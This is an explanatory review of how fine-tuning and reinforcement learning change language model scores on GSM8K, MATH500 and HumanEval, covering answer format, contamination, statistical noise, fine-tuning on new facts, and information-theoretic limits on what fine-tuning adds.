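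On GSM8K and MATH500, by contrast, both the base and the RL models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the RL models gained almost nothing from format when programs read the boxed answers. Answer format therefore explains much less of the narrow improvement in math than of the apparent transfer to other subjects.

In a pair of models with 32 billion weights, Lyu found that format explained only about 2% of the gain. Lyu also used different prompts from the original developers, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published score. The study covers RL but not SFT, and it includes no programming tests. The problem could still be common, because at least 13 of the 17 published multiple-choice results outside math and code that Lyu surveyed came from programs that extract answers from generated text.

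### Understated baselines

A starting score that is too low inflates the measured gain. Lyu cites a 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined seven RL papers and found that most reported lower scores for base models than the official ones, partly because of answer format.

The prompt can also make a gain look larger than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template, fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's, sharply lowered two Qwen base models' scores on MATH500. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's large apparent gain from RL only brought its score back to what it had achieved without the template before RL.

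In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), researchers rewarded the same model only for formatting its answer properly, whether or not the answer was right. On MATH500, the share of answers that were properly formatted rose from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share that were correct rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. If only properly formatted answers can count as correct, 71% of them were right before training and 73% afterwards, so better formatting would account for about three-quarters of the gain in correct answers.

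Format does not explain all of the gains. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers, but on MATH500 and two other tests, accuracy kept rising after most answers were already boxed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding a model for confidence in its own output generally worked better than rewarding it for format alone.

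The length of training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded answers both strictly, requiring the trained format, and leniently. Formatting changed first. When they trained for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They interpret this as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger formatting effect.

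### Practice on the type of question

Developers often choose training data with the tests in mind, for instance by adding question-answer pairs to pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". Unlike a leak, it does not involve the test questions themselves.

Researchers compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero.

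For example, suppose two models were pretrained on equally useful text, but only the first was also trained on word problems. The first might score 50% on GSM8K and the second 30%. Training both on the same large set of word problems helps the second far more, because the first already has much of the benefit. If the gap closes, the first model's earlier training on word problems probably caused it, but if a gap remains, the first model has some advantage that training on these problems does not provide.

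The team checked the method by creating such a gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same kinds of data, and the copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further training of both groups removed the difference.

They also found that newer models had no significant lead over older ones on ARC when scored by the probability they gave each answer, but had a large lead when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain that difference, but memorizing the questions would not.

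Even after equal fine-tuning, scores still rose with pretraining compute, which fits the earlier comparison in which LLaMA-2 pulled further ahead of LLaMA after identical fine-tuning. A gap that closes also does not prove that the newer models' ability was illusory. The 600,000 math examples included MetaMathQA, which alone had more than quadrupled Llama-2 7B's GSM8K score. Practice on that scale may teach a model to solve word problems more reliably, not just familiarize it with the test.

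Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used RL instead to give the models equal practice. Each model trained on one labelled question, then on the test questions without their answers. For each of these unlabelled questions, the training treated the model's own most common answer as correct. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led their base model by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after this procedure. Scores were nearly the same on test questions held out of the training, so the models had not simply overfitted.

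With this procedure, the base model could reach similar scores without the specialised datasets that other teams had used. The procedure is itself RL on math problems, so it cannot show that RL adds nothing. DeepSeek's distilled model kept its lead, which suggests that training on a stronger model's long solutions gave it more than familiarity.

When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller Qwen math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH500 scores differed by more than 16 points. The result of equalizing practice through SFT therefore also depends on which dataset the researchers pick.

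### Leaked questions

If a model has already seen a test's questions and answers, its score may reflect memory. A leak into pretraining data raises the score before fine-tuning and can hide a real gain, while a leak into fine-tuning data creates a false gain.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for leaked questions by having people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Annotators shown five problems, four old and one new, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

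The largest drops from GSM8K to the new problems were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with partial memorization. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, so the score that developers were trying to raise can be a poor measure of a fine-tuned model's ability.

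Memorization explained only part of the models' scores, however. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the center of the range for the new versions. Leaked questions could explain this, but every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, many models would show the same pattern.

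In another experiment, adding an irrelevant but plausible clause to a question lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models at the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The newest models they tested were early versions of OpenAI's o1, so the result is evidence about models from 2024, not current ones.

### How much scores vary by chance

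Even without leaks or format problems, a model may do well because a test happens to contain questions that suit it. If a model would solve a share p of all similar questions, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

| Test | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error at 50% correct | Standard error at 90% correct |
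|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, a two-point gain on HumanEval is about three more problems solved, or half a standard error, which is no evidence of improvement. The same gain on GSM8K is about 26 more problems, or one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not convincing.

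A better way to check for chance is to test both models on the same questions and count only those on which their results differ. If fine-tuning gains b questions and loses c, the net change is b − c, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c) questions. Suppose a model gains 60 GSM8K questions and loses 34, raising its score by two points. The net gain of 26 is 2.7 times its standard error of 9.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model instead gains 200 and loses 174, the net gain is the same, but the standard error is 19.3 and chance could easily explain it.

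Teams often average many attempts at each AIME problem. Hou and colleagues used 32, and Huan and colleagues used 10. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts on the score, but the exam still has only 30 problems, so a model that is good at geometry will benefit in a year with many geometry problems.

Chance also accounts for some of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted as fragile reasoning. They divided their new questions into 50 sets of 100, and one model's best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The sets reuse the same templates, which should make the spread somewhat smaller, but a 15-point gap would still be unsurprising for a model that makes occasional mistakes.

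These calculations don't cover differences between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, in a different random order, can give different scores. The standard errors of about 0.4 points that Hou and colleagues report for their averages leave out this variation. Choosing the best of several runs also biases the result upward. If five equally good models each score about 50% on separate sets of 164 exercises, the best score will on average be 4.5 points too high.

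### Designing a sound comparison

To find out what fine-tuning on math solutions changed, a team needs to test the base model and the fine-tuned version with the same prompts, length limit and grading program. The team should save every answer and report how many the program could read. Lyu recommends scoring the saved answers again with a second program, which requires no further training.

The base model's prompt should include a few worked examples, so that the model does not lose points for answering in the wrong format. A second baseline, fine-tuned on about 100 examples, would be useful. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the first 100 examples fixed nearly all of Llama-3 8B's formatting errors on GSM8K, so any further gain from the full dataset would be unlikely to come from better formatting.

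The test questions should be newer than both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, or come from a set that has stayed private. The team should repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and choose settings using questions that are not in the test. It should measure transfer on tasks chosen in advance from outside the training data. For a model trained on math, these should include programming exercises with unit tests, and the team should check that the grading program extracts the code correctly.

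## Experiments on teaching a model facts it never saw in pretraining

Gudibande and colleagues claim that a small fine-tuning set cannot make up for weaker pretraining. This is hard to check with GSM8K and HumanEval, because a model's score can rise without the model learning anything new. Facts are easier to study because researchers can ask a model for a fact many times before training to see whether the model already knows it, or invent a fact that no model has seen.

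In experiments of this kind, fine-tuning did add new facts, but slowly, and it often made the model worse at recalling old ones.

### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database. One question was about the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they collected one answer generated by always picking the most probable token and 16 generated with some randomness. They then sorted the facts by the results.

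| Group | Most probable answer | Random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | right in all ten prompts | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | right in some prompts | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, each with a different share of unknown facts. In some runs they stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In others they trained for 50 passes.

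The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered all of them correctly, so fine-tuning can add facts, at least in the wording used for training.

The harm appeared on the test questions, which covered facts outside the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the test facts were unknown to the model, so the highest realistic score was about 67%. The table shows the results when all the training facts came from one group.

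| Training facts | All test questions: at peak → after 50 passes | Highly known test facts: at peak → after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known test facts wrong. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall score, which suggests that training is most useful on facts a model recalls only some of the time.

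The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Suppose half the set is unknown. Once the model has learned all the known half and none of the rest, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, although by less.

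Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. The team also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer. But the model answered only 59% of all test questions, so it got about 36% of them right, fewer than before the change.

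That experiment used one model and short answers. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted facts in the same way for two other models, fine-tuned them only on maybe-known facts and then retested the rest. For Qwen2-7B, 31% of the weakly known facts moved up to one of the two better groups, compared with 3% of the unknown facts. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43% and 8%. Some facts change groups by chance because the sorting depends on answers that vary randomly, but fine-tuning clearly brought out weakly known facts more often than unknown ones.

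### Why new facts disturb old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on biographies of invented people to follow the process from the start. The usual network had 44 million weights and learned six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, for each of 64,000 people. The program that wrote the biographies varied their wording. The researchers tested the network on sentence patterns it had not seen for each person, so it could not answer correctly just by repeating a memorized sentence.

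The network learned in three stages. It first learned which values were common overall, such as the cities where many people live. Its loss then plateaued for a period roughly proportional to the number of people, while the network developed its attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens, such as a name, to predict later ones. Finally, it began to learn who had which attributes. When the researchers gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

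As soon as the network began to learn about individuals, it also made confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning on new people then had to overcome these predictions. Within the first few hundred updates, the network's performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the network learned about the new people and kept some knowledge of the original ones.

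Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the network relearn what it had lost, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining caused no such collapse. It raised accuracy on 120,000 rarely seen people from about 50% to nearly 70%. As with the maybe-known facts, more training on partly learned facts was safe and useful.

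Zucchet and colleagues think that learning about new people overwrites associations stored in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position separately. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network with no attention at all showed the same collapse when it learned new pairs of random items.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw a different explanation from experiments on an existing language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented 3,000 people and taught the model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, with up to 50 rewordings of each biography, leaving the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes on questions about four attributes. In each run, the questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, while those about the other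 three concerned known people. The table compares these runs with one that used only known people. All test questions concern people or facts the model had learned before fine-tuning.

| Attribute with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute | Average of the other three | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 → 25.2 | 53.7 → 52.0 | 19.9 → 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 48.6 | 19.9 → 16.8 |
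| Field of study | 51.9 → 24.4 | 54.7 → 53.7 | 19.9 → 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 → 17.9 | 57.3 → 55.7 | 19.9 → 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half, while accuracy on the others changed little. The drop came after only three passes, which seems at odds with the finding that early stopping avoids such harm. But the fine-tuning data in this experiment also had no examples of that question about known people, which may explain some of the drop. When the researchers kept some known people in the affected part of the data, accuracy fell more gradually.

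The old facts often remained in the model. In another run, the model learned from examples about unknown people to give the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death. Its accuracy on that question for known people fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, but it still gave their year of death in 66.9% of cases, as often as before. Since adding ten to a year is easy, the training seems to have disrupted recall for one type of question while leaving the fact in place.

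Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the name in the question was weaker after training on unknown facts. Penalizing changes in attention during training reduced the damage, which suggests that attention was part of the cause. Both teams' results may be right, because one team trained a small network only on biographies and the other changed how a general language model answers questions.

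The drop in accuracy spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on slightly reworded versions of the affected questions, even when the rewording changed the meaning. It fell by only 6 or 7 points when the wording was very different.

Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers placed questions about known people at the end of training instead of mixing them in. When these questions made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. It also recovered on attributes that the final questions did not cover, so the change did more than reteach particular facts. Dong and colleagues had seen something similar when a few hundred math solutions in the last stage of training restored much of a model's GSM8K score.

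### How much a weight can store

One possible reason for the difficulty is that a model runs out of capacity to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so choosing one city from 200 takes about 7.6 bits.

They trained networks from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they had generated every attribute at random, they knew exactly how much information the data contained. They then worked out how much of it a network had learned from its loss on names and attributes:

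R = N · [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

R is the number of bits per weight, N the number of people and P the number of weights. N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible sets of attributes, about 2 × 10¹⁴. p₁ and p₂ are the network's average losses on names and attributes. The second term is zero if the network can only guess a person's attributes at random, and 47.6 bits if it predicts them perfectly, since p₂ is then zero.

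With 10 million people, a perfect network also learns about 4 bits per person by knowing which names are in use. The total is 516 million bits, which requires about 258 million weights at 2 bits per weight. The ratio held for networks with 1 million to 500 million weights and for several designs. If it also holds at 7 billion weights, a model of that size could store 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

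Networks stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times. These counts measure appearances of a fact rather than passes through the data, since one pass through a large web collection can include a well-known fact thousands of times.

A model fine-tuned for three passes on a set that mentions each fact once sees each fact three times. Comparing this with the number of exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments helps explain why a typical fine-tuning run leaves most new facts unlearned. It does not show that three exposures teach nothing, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not test so few and their networks started with no knowledge of language. PaLM 2-S learned thousands of unknown facts within 50 passes.

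Lack of capacity is a less likely explanation. Even at a generous 50 bits each, 6,142 facts take up about 307,000 bits, which would fill about 154,000 of the network's billions of weights. No one has measured how much free capacity a pretrained model has, but a few thousand facts should not need much.

Networks that saw one fixed biography of each person 1,000 times stored almost as many bits as those that saw varied versions. However, an earlier study by the same two authors found that a network trained on a single wording can often repeat the text but can hardly ever use the fact to answer a question. Repeating an unchanged fine-tuning set therefore doesn't fully replace the varied mentions in pretraining text.

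Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained hundreds of networks with up to 1.5 billion weights and measured how much uniformly random data each could memorize. Random data contain no patterns, so a network can only memorize them. The two estimates measure somewhat different things but are within a factor of two of each other. Neither suggests that a small fine-tuning set is too large for a model to hold.

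### Rewriting a small collection of texts

If a model needs many varied mentions of a fact, developers can generate them. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of text based on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 first listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how each pair and each group of three related to one another in that text.

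The team trained Llama 3 8B on the new text for two passes, mixed with ordinary web text to limit forgetting. They then tested the model, without access to the originals, on 4,609 four-option questions about them.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, after training on the rewritten text | 56.2 |
| GPT-4, without the texts | 51.3 |
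| Llama 3 8B, untrained, with relevant passages supplied | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained, with relevant passages supplied | 62.6 |

The trained model answered about 770 more questions correctly, and it beat GPT-4 answering without the texts. This is good evidence that the model learned new facts, since most of the new knowledge must have come from the documents. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens left the model slightly worse than before. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as the amount of text grew, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

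The rewritten text states connections that the originals leave implicit, but it adds no outside facts. If one chapter says that a captain commands a certain ship and another says that the ship was built on Mars, the rewritten text can say that the captain commands a ship built on Mars. Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this process. It predicts that accuracy rises as the text states more connections, then levels off once the text covers everything that follows from the originals.

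The method avoids the limit by using a much larger dataset. To learn 265 short texts, the model processed over 900 million tokens, almost nine times the number of tokens in MetaMathQA. Developers adding knowledge of a whole field use far more. Yang and colleagues list 50 to 55 billion unique tokens for Llemma, a mathematical model, and 520 to 620 billion for Code Llama, a programming model. Supplying the relevant passages with each question worked slightly better than training, without changing the weights.

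### From facts to procedures

Solving a word problem or writing a function depends more on procedures, which are methods that work for many inputs, than on isolated facts. A person who learns to calculate the slope of a line can do it for any two points, but knowing one person's birthday does not help with anyone else's.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn the two kinds of knowledge from different documents. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions. The math questions covered slopes for both models, plus two-step arithmetic for the smaller one and linear equations for the larger one.

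For every question, the researchers estimated the influence of 5 million passages from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. A passage's influence is how much more probable the model's answer would become if the passage counted for more in training. Retraining the model without each passage in turn would take far too much compute, so they approximated influence by comparing how a passage shifts the weights in training with how the weights would have to shift to make the answer more probable. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, retraining without the passages with the highest estimated influence lowered accuracy more than retraining without random ones.

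A passage that influenced one slope problem tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers, but factual questions mostly had no such overlap. The researchers also searched each question's 500 most influential passages for the answer.

| Model | Answer found: factual questions | Answer found: math questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

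The sampled passages did contain the results of many arithmetic steps, but the passages with those results were not among the most influential. For slope problems, the influential passages often explained how to calculate a slope or did it in code. At least one such passage was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. But code was also common among the passages that made correct reasoning less probable.

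Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine methods from many documents instead of looking up answers. Their evidence is limited because they sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, ignored fine-tuning and chose easy math that the models usually got right. Still, the same passages influenced different questions mostly when the questions were of the same type. Passages that influenced slope problems did not generally influence linear equations, which fits the narrow transfer seen in many fine-tuning experiments.

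Changes in models over time also suggest that facts and procedures behave differently. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts, many of them obscure, that cannot be worked out by reasoning. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did not answer measurably more of the questions correctly than older models of the same size. But small models have improved quickly on standard tests of reasoning and other skills. Some of that improvement may come from training on test-like questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for GSM8K, but such training would not help with obscure facts.

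### What this means for GSM8K and HumanEval

Missing facts are unlikely to be the main reason a model fails on GSM8K. The problems supply most of the numbers, and the outside knowledge they require, such as the number of days in a week, appears constantly in pretraining text. HumanEval requires more outside knowledge, including Python's grammar and the names of common functions such as `sorted`, but a base model trained on plenty of code has seen these many thousands of times. The small GPT models that preceded Codex had not seen them that often, which may be one reason they could hardly program.

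Fine-tuning also tends to repeat procedures more often than facts. In a set of 7,500 questions about different people's birthdays, the model sees each birthday once per pass. GSM8K's 7,500 training problems contain at least 15,000 steps, and nearly all of them use one of four operations. The model still has to learn which operation to use in each situation, but similar situations also recur. This probably helps explain why training on a few thousand examples can raise a GSM8K score substantially but leave most new facts unlearned.

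The experiments on facts therefore support the claim by Gudibande and colleagues only for broad factual knowledge. They do not show that fine-tuning cannot teach arithmetic or programming. The number of examples required to teach a model a procedure depends on the procedure's complexity, which none of these experiments varied.

Knowledge matters more on harder tests. A competition problem may depend on a theorem that few web pages explain, and a programming task may involve a library released after pretraining ended. The model may then need both the missing fact and a method for using it. A fine-tuning set that mentions the theorem only once, in a worked solution, gives the model little chance to learn it.

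## Theory: how much information fine-tuning has to supply

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining. They inferred from it that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

They tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and they tended to prefer the model to a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The model could hold a conversation of several turns even though the 1,000 examples included none, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

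These results show that a few examples can turn a strong base model into a usable chatbot. They are weak evidence about math or code, because the judges only indicated which answer they preferred. Raghavendra and colleagues later found that the preferred model can be much worse at arithmetic.

The hypothesis is also hard to test as worded. Suppose a model solves 40% of GSM8K before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. A supporter and a critic could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model already had the ability to solve the extra 30%.

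### Measuring a task by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length in bits. A task, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ on average:

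C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to understand English as well as calculate. The second definition lets the program use the weights θ of a language model without counting them in its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the amount of information that the model holds about the task:

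I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program took a billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it, the model would hold all but 5,000 of the billion bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program with access to a pretrained model can reach a high score on many complex tasks of practical interest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting thresholds for "short" and "high".

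No general method can find the shortest program for every task. But any program that works gives an upper bound, because the shortest one cannot be longer than it. The researchers looked for short programs in three ways, each of which corresponds to an older argument for the hypothesis:

- **Training data.** The program contains compressed examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
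- **Adapter weights.** The program contains the numbers that LoRA or a similar method has already learned, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and places it before each question. The weights do not change.

The program uses the model itself to compress the examples. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its SFT loss measured in bits. A token with a probability near 1 takes almost no bits, one with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.05 takes 4.3. As the program fine-tunes the model on each batch, later examples become easier to predict and take fewer bits.

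### Results on GSM8K

The team tested Olmo3 and SmolLM3, two families of open models with published training data. The table shows some of the scores and the program lengths that reached them.

| Weights available to the program | Program length | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2 |
| Olmo3-32B, pretrained | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4 |
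| Olmo3-7B, random weights | best at any length | 1.1 |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes) | 67.6 |
| SmolLM3 (3B), pretrained | 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) | 58.4 |
| SmolLM3 (3B), after all later training | about 10,000 bits | about 82.8 |

On their own, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, shorter than many emails, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs work by prompting, and the Python script for that method takes up 3,704 bits. If this program uses prompting, its prompt accounts for only about 650 bits. Some of the gain surely comes from putting answers in a form that the grader can read. A program about 280 times as long added 6 points, and still longer ones added little.

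When Olmo3-7B started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, none of the three methods got it above 1.1%. Training on the math examples alone therefore did not work in these tests. A long enough program could still do better without a pretrained model, since it could contain the pretrained weights.

Similarly, SmolLM3's 6-gigabyte program probably just contains a complete fine-tuned model, since three billion weights at 16 bits each take up almost exactly that much space. The researchers trained such models on MetaMathQA, which compresses to about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that contained the compressed data and repeated the training would produce the same weights, and therefore the same score, at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues warn that their lengths are upper bounds, and this one looks very loose. They tried to shorten their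 programs by combining a little data with a few trained weights, but it didn't help, and they could not tell whether their lengths were near the minimum or the method was poor.

After all its later training, SmolLM3 reached a much higher score, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed it. The researchers conclude that post-training, the stages of fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining, makes abilities from pretraining far easier to reach. But the post-training data for both model families included GSM8K's training questions or material based on them, so the models had already practiced for the test. SmolLM3 had also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the end of its first pretraining stage and the start of post-training, so some of its gain could be new ability.

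### How much new information a dataset can add

The idea of counting training data as a program leads to a simple limit on what fine-tuning can add. A computer calculates the fine-tuned weights θ′ from the base weights θ, the dataset D and the training code A, including its settings and the seed for its random numbers. Anyone who has the base weights can therefore recreate the fine-tuned ones from the data and the code:

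K(θ′ | θ) ≤ length(D) + length(A) + c

K(θ′ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that turns the base weights into the fine-tuned ones, and c is a small constant. Training may change billions of weights, but the changes cannot contain more new information than the data and code do.

For SmolLM3 and MetaMathQA, the data contain about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and the code adds a few thousand. The model has about 3 × 10⁹ weights, so at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for factual knowledge, it could hold 6 × 10⁹ bits. The dataset can therefore fill at most 1/200 of the model's capacity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a similar comparison to criticize methods that compress the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to 1 bit per weight. For SmolLM3, the compressed difference would still be 100 times larger than the data used to produce it.

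MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples compress to an average of only 76 bits each. Many of them reword or re-solve the same questions, so the model can already predict much of their text by the time it reaches them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the same idea as a message between two people. Both have the base model, the training code and the questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender compresses the first answer with the model and transmits it, both train their copies on it, and they go on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the same fine-tuned model as the sender without having received a single weight. (The receiver starts with the questions, so a full count has to include those too.)

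Not all the bits in the message help with new questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number that the final model would still need for the same number of unseen answers:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Excess description length (EDL) is the total number of bits needed to send the n training answers, minus n × L_test. Each training answer is compressed with the model as it stood just before training on that answer, and L_test is the average number of bits the final model needs for a new answer. If 1,000 answers take 60,000 bits to send and the final model needs an average of 40 bits for each new one, the model has absorbed 20,000 bits that are useful beyond the training set. If the answers are random, the expected EDL is zero, however thoroughly the model memorizes them.

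The limit is tighter for some datasets than for others. Gudibande and colleagues used up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. At 2 bits per token, which is probably generous, these contain 300 million bits, or about 1% of what a 13-billion-weight model could hold. That supports their view that such data cannot replace better pretraining. DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens of long solutions. Even at half a bit per token, these contain over 2 billion bits, about 70% of the capacity of the smallest model that DeepSeek trained on them, so the limit hardly constrains what that model could have learned from them.

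Thirty million bits is also a lot in absolute terms, enough to encode all the attributes of nearly 600,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Fine-tuning runs usually store far less because they repeat each new fact too few times.

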